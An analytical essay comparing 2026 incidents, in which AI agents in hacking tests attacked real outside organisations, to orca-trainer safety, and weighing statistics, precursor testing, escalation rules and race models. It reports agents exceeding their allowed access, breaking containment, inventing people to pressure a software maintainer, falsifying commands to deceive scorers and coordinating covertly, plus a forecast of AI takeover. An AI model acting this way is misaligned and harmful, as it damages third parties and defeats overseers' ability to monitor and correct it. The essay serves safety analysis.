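Axios reported in late August that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Meta had also said that their models hacked real systems in tests before release. Anthropic's cases came from misconfigured tests that went back to April and affected three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic announced them on 30 July, so OpenAI's staff could not have used them in May or June as a public example of what agents in a hacking test might do.

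A series of disclosures after a famous incident is weak evidence that such incidents are becoming more common, because people have started looking for them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, between 25 and 28 July, agents it had given a hacking challenge took action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's staff spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. They have found no resulting harm. On 4 August, a second testing organisation also reported cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers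 find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

OpenAI's breach had been public for four days when AISI's incident began. Whether AISI should have taken it as a warning depends on how the breach is described. It was directly relevant as a case of agents attacking outsiders to complete a hard test, but hardly relevant as a failure of isolation, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and none of them tried to break out of their test environment. The broader description, of agents attacking outsiders, is the obvious one now that both incidents are known. AISI's criticism of itself does not depend on OpenAI's breach. AISI said it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

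### What the logs can measure

AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. The total for each model is more informative:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

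(AISI gives the total of ten and says that one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the nine for Mythos 5 follow by subtraction.)

No marine park has figures like these, because no park can repeat the same situation with the same animal 43 times. If the runs were independent, the true rate for AISI's mixture of models would probably lie between 4 and 15 per cent. The real uncertainty is wider because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used. The 44 clean runs offer limited reassurance, because they were split among five models and, by the rule of three, are compatible with a rate of up to about 7 per cent.

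These are rates of incidents. Calculating a false-alarm rate would also require counting how often a warning sign appeared in the runs without incidents. AISI could do this for its own alert about unusual data transfers, since it has records of all 122 runs.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio for one warning sign, which is that none of its models had ever solved the task. Such tasks made up 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) in its hacking test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The ratio is therefore at least 4, and higher if the agents discussed many tasks. The sign is a circumstance rather than a behaviour, and OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks before the test began. Someone picked out the sign after the incident, which would normally count against it, but AISI separately concluded that near-impossible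 tasks probably push agents towards rule-breaking. However, the ratio concerns which tasks agents discussed, not which agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

Developers can also change one condition and run the test again. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, their tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. If AISI's 8 per cent fell a hundredfold, it would be about 1 run in 1,200. To show that the rate was no higher than that, a tester would need about 3,700 runs without an incident, which is feasible in a laboratory but not at an orca park. A million runs at that rate would still produce about 800 incidents.

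The logs have weaknesses too. OpenAI searched its records with automated monitors that read the agents' written reasoning, and found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It had first improved the monitors' recall, or hit rate, "using the hindsight of our investigation". Whether the improved monitors would have helped in May depends on how often they flag harmless runs.

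An orca cannot alter the report on its own behaviour, but these agents tried to. Cotra found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but human investigators read the same records. The inquiry was also limited in time. Its three investigators spent a total of six days working at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), notes in his summary that OpenAI chose the period they examined, 7 to 13 July.

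None of these measurements can show how often an incident of this kind comes before a catastrophe, because no AI catastrophe has happened. SeaWorld's injury count was small, but it included deaths. The likelihood ratio for AI can't be calculated, because nobody knows how often such incidents occur in worlds heading for a catastrophe or in worlds that will be fine. Models also change within months, so a rate measured for Mythos 5 in July may be a poor guide to its successor's.

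### Precursor capabilities

Many developers plan to detect danger before an incident happens. Their safety policies rely on tests for precursor capabilities, which are skills a model should acquire before dangerous ones. If a model fails these tests, the developer assumes it is safe to build a somewhat more capable model, then tests again. SeaWorld's precursors were behaviours that were supposed to give warning seconds before an attack, rather than months.

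Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, consider this approach unjustified because it assumes that precursor skills exist, are measurable, and will be found by testers before the dangerous skills appear. They say it can fail if the gap between the two skills is shorter than the interval between tests, or if both skills appear at once, for example because one improvement in training produced both.

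Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a failed test does not show that a model lacks a skill. Testers first found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5 per cent of a set of software flaws. With better tools, the same model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests give a firm lower limit on what a model can do and can help to assess misuse by people, but they doubt that tests can assess what a model would do on its own initiative.

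The July breach does not fit neatly into any of their failures. Agents communicated without permission and reached the internet about two months before they broke into Hugging Face. People at OpenAI saw the behaviour during this warning period, but the response failed. One case does not show that such a period is normal, and Barnett and Thiergart's objection about timing is still unanswered for more dangerous skills. But better tests for precursors would not have helped much in June, because staff had already found the message board and advised that the run could continue.

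### Rules for escalating an incident

An alternative is to decide in advance which events a developer has to report upwards, so that on-call staff don't have to judge how an incident will end. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria and applies them to ten real or constructed incidents. Three kinds of event lead to immediate escalation even if nobody has been hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and loss of the developer's control. Other criteria cover groups of small incidents that share a cause, and near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

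Their model for the first rule is the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must report from the first case. Existing AI laws mostly require reports only after harm. According to Gomez and colleagues, nearly all the incidents that the EU's AI Act makes reportable must involve harm. One threshold in California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach would fall far below that threshold, since it did no major damage to the company or its customers, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. SB 53 also covers one event without confirmed harm, a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls. The falsified commands in July might qualify, although the agents meant to deceive a scoring program rather than their developer.

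Under the framework of Gomez and colleagues, a board on which supposedly isolated agents swapped information could arguably have counted as a loss of control on 27 June. The agents that responders found in charge of a company service on 5 July would have been a stronger case. Classifying either as a loss of control would have taken the decision away from whoever was on call.

The stress test has the same limitation as the dog-bite videos because it started from cases already known as incidents. The criteria escalated five of the ten cases, raised a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. These results give some indication of what the criteria miss, but not of how many harmless events they would send to senior managers or regulators. That number could be large, since METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating in its own tests alone. Grouping incidents also creates the problem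 that SeaWorld's managers would have had in sorting 100 reports by every possible feature. Gomez and colleagues reduce this problem by fixing the types of shared cause and the time limits beforehand.

They also point to aviation, where the rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Such rules are meant to prevent reviews like the one in 1999 that criticised SeaWorld's trainers for ending a show early.

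### How much the incidents foretell

Cotra makes the boldest forecast. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks another increase of the same size in scale, cooperation and deceit could lead agents to try to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of this within six months. Newer models might then join them, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take control of its work. She also doubts there will be another warning as clear, because these agents hardly tried to hide from people and later ones might.

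Her account of being surprised is useful evidence. She lists five things she had wrong when she began, including the number of agents, which she had imagined as a few separate escapes. She wrote the list afterwards, but hindsight bias would tend to shorten it. Her forecast is much less secure because it extends a line through two points on a scale with no units, and "feels like" fairly describes how she arrived at 50 per cent.

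One reader of her post listed the ways a takeover might happen and thought most would be impossible within six months. Another replied that she meant only the first step, the hidden presence. A third questioned calling the system a rogue agent, suggesting that it was simply trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. That description fits OpenAI's findings well, but a system that breaks into outside companies merely to pass a test is still dangerous to them.

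*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new and that the better question is why this one caught people's attention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* partly supports this. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both exceeding the task and some deception. METR chose the cases partly because they were interesting, relied heavily on what companies had published and can't rule out worse ones, so the list doesn't show how common such cases are. No agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence. In the July hack, agents falsified some of their own records and hundreds of them cooperated, which was new compared with those cases.

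The most serious reason for caution is that the tests did not resemble ordinary use. OpenAI and AISI had both switched off safeguards. AISI saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely they would be elsewhere or whether the agents always knew that their actions were real. This is a strong argument against concluding that a customer's chatbot will start hacking, but a weak one against worrying about laboratories, where these conditions actually existed and real people were affected.

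### Whether anyone acts on it

Evidence is mixed on whether people recognized the breach as a warning. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to ask for more details and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. But the columnist in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thought few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach implied. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* says reporters noted that there were few questions about it when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress.

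Tan argues that recognising a warning shot would make no difference. He models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do everything people's minds can, where the first to deploy it wins nearly everything and a catastrophe would ruin both. Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 2,000. Whoever deploys first can expect 90 − 10 − 200, or −120. Whoever waits while the other deploys gets no prize but still faces the catastrophe, and can expect −200. Deploying is better by 80 however large the catastrophe is, because the expected loss from it is the same either way.

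Both therefore deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", which grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. If a warning shot persuaded both sides that the chance of catastrophe was 50 per cent, deploying first would still be better by 40. In this version, the rivals would hold back only if they believed the chance was 90 per cent or more.

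The cancellation depends on each side assuming that the other will deploy. Tan cites a contrary model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players choose whether to race at all, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He treats his own model as describing a race that has already begun. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether rivals can still influence each other, and a warning shot could help settle that if each side saw the other respond to it.

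OpenAI responded by quarantining the research model, delaying major training runs and holding back its next model, Astra, until September. This does not refute Tan, since a few weeks' delay at one company is compatible with a race, and OpenAI had its own damaged systems to repair. Altman told reporters that he "wouldn't use the word deceleration", though he saw a need to pace the technology as models become more capable.

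Tan proposes two remedies that would change developers' calculations. One is to share the prize, so that whoever comes second loses less. The other is to make the developer privately liable for an unsafe deployment, because a penalty that falls on one company alone does not cancel out. On this view, the attorneys general might do more to slow the race than any amount of alarm, if their inquiries led to real penalties. Strict liability for wild animals similarly makes the owner pay for the harm.

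### Animals and AI agents

OpenAI's and AISI's accounts do not rest on any comparison with animals, so likening their incidents to an orca's attack is only an analogy. The analogy is closest in how people judge the record afterwards. In both cases, reviewers know the outcome, staff saw ambiguous behaviour during risky work that usually went well, and a general hazard had been recorded before the harm. Both organisations also trained by reward, and Axios reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting parts of their environment they were not meant to use.

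The analogy is much weaker for predicting what will happen next. Tilikum was one animal with a lasting character, and SeaWorld could study him for 18 years. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model at once and replace the model within months. Earlier deaths had shown the worst that an orca could do, but the catastrophe that AI warning shots are supposed to precede has no precedent.

The remedy also only partly applies to AI. With protected contact, a trainer's safety no longer depended on an orca's mood, and AISI drew a similar lesson, that containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. But OpenAI had a barrier in July, and its agents searched for weaknesses and found them. A developer therefore has to monitor the agents as well as the barrier, using warning signs with few enough false alarms for on-call staff to act on.
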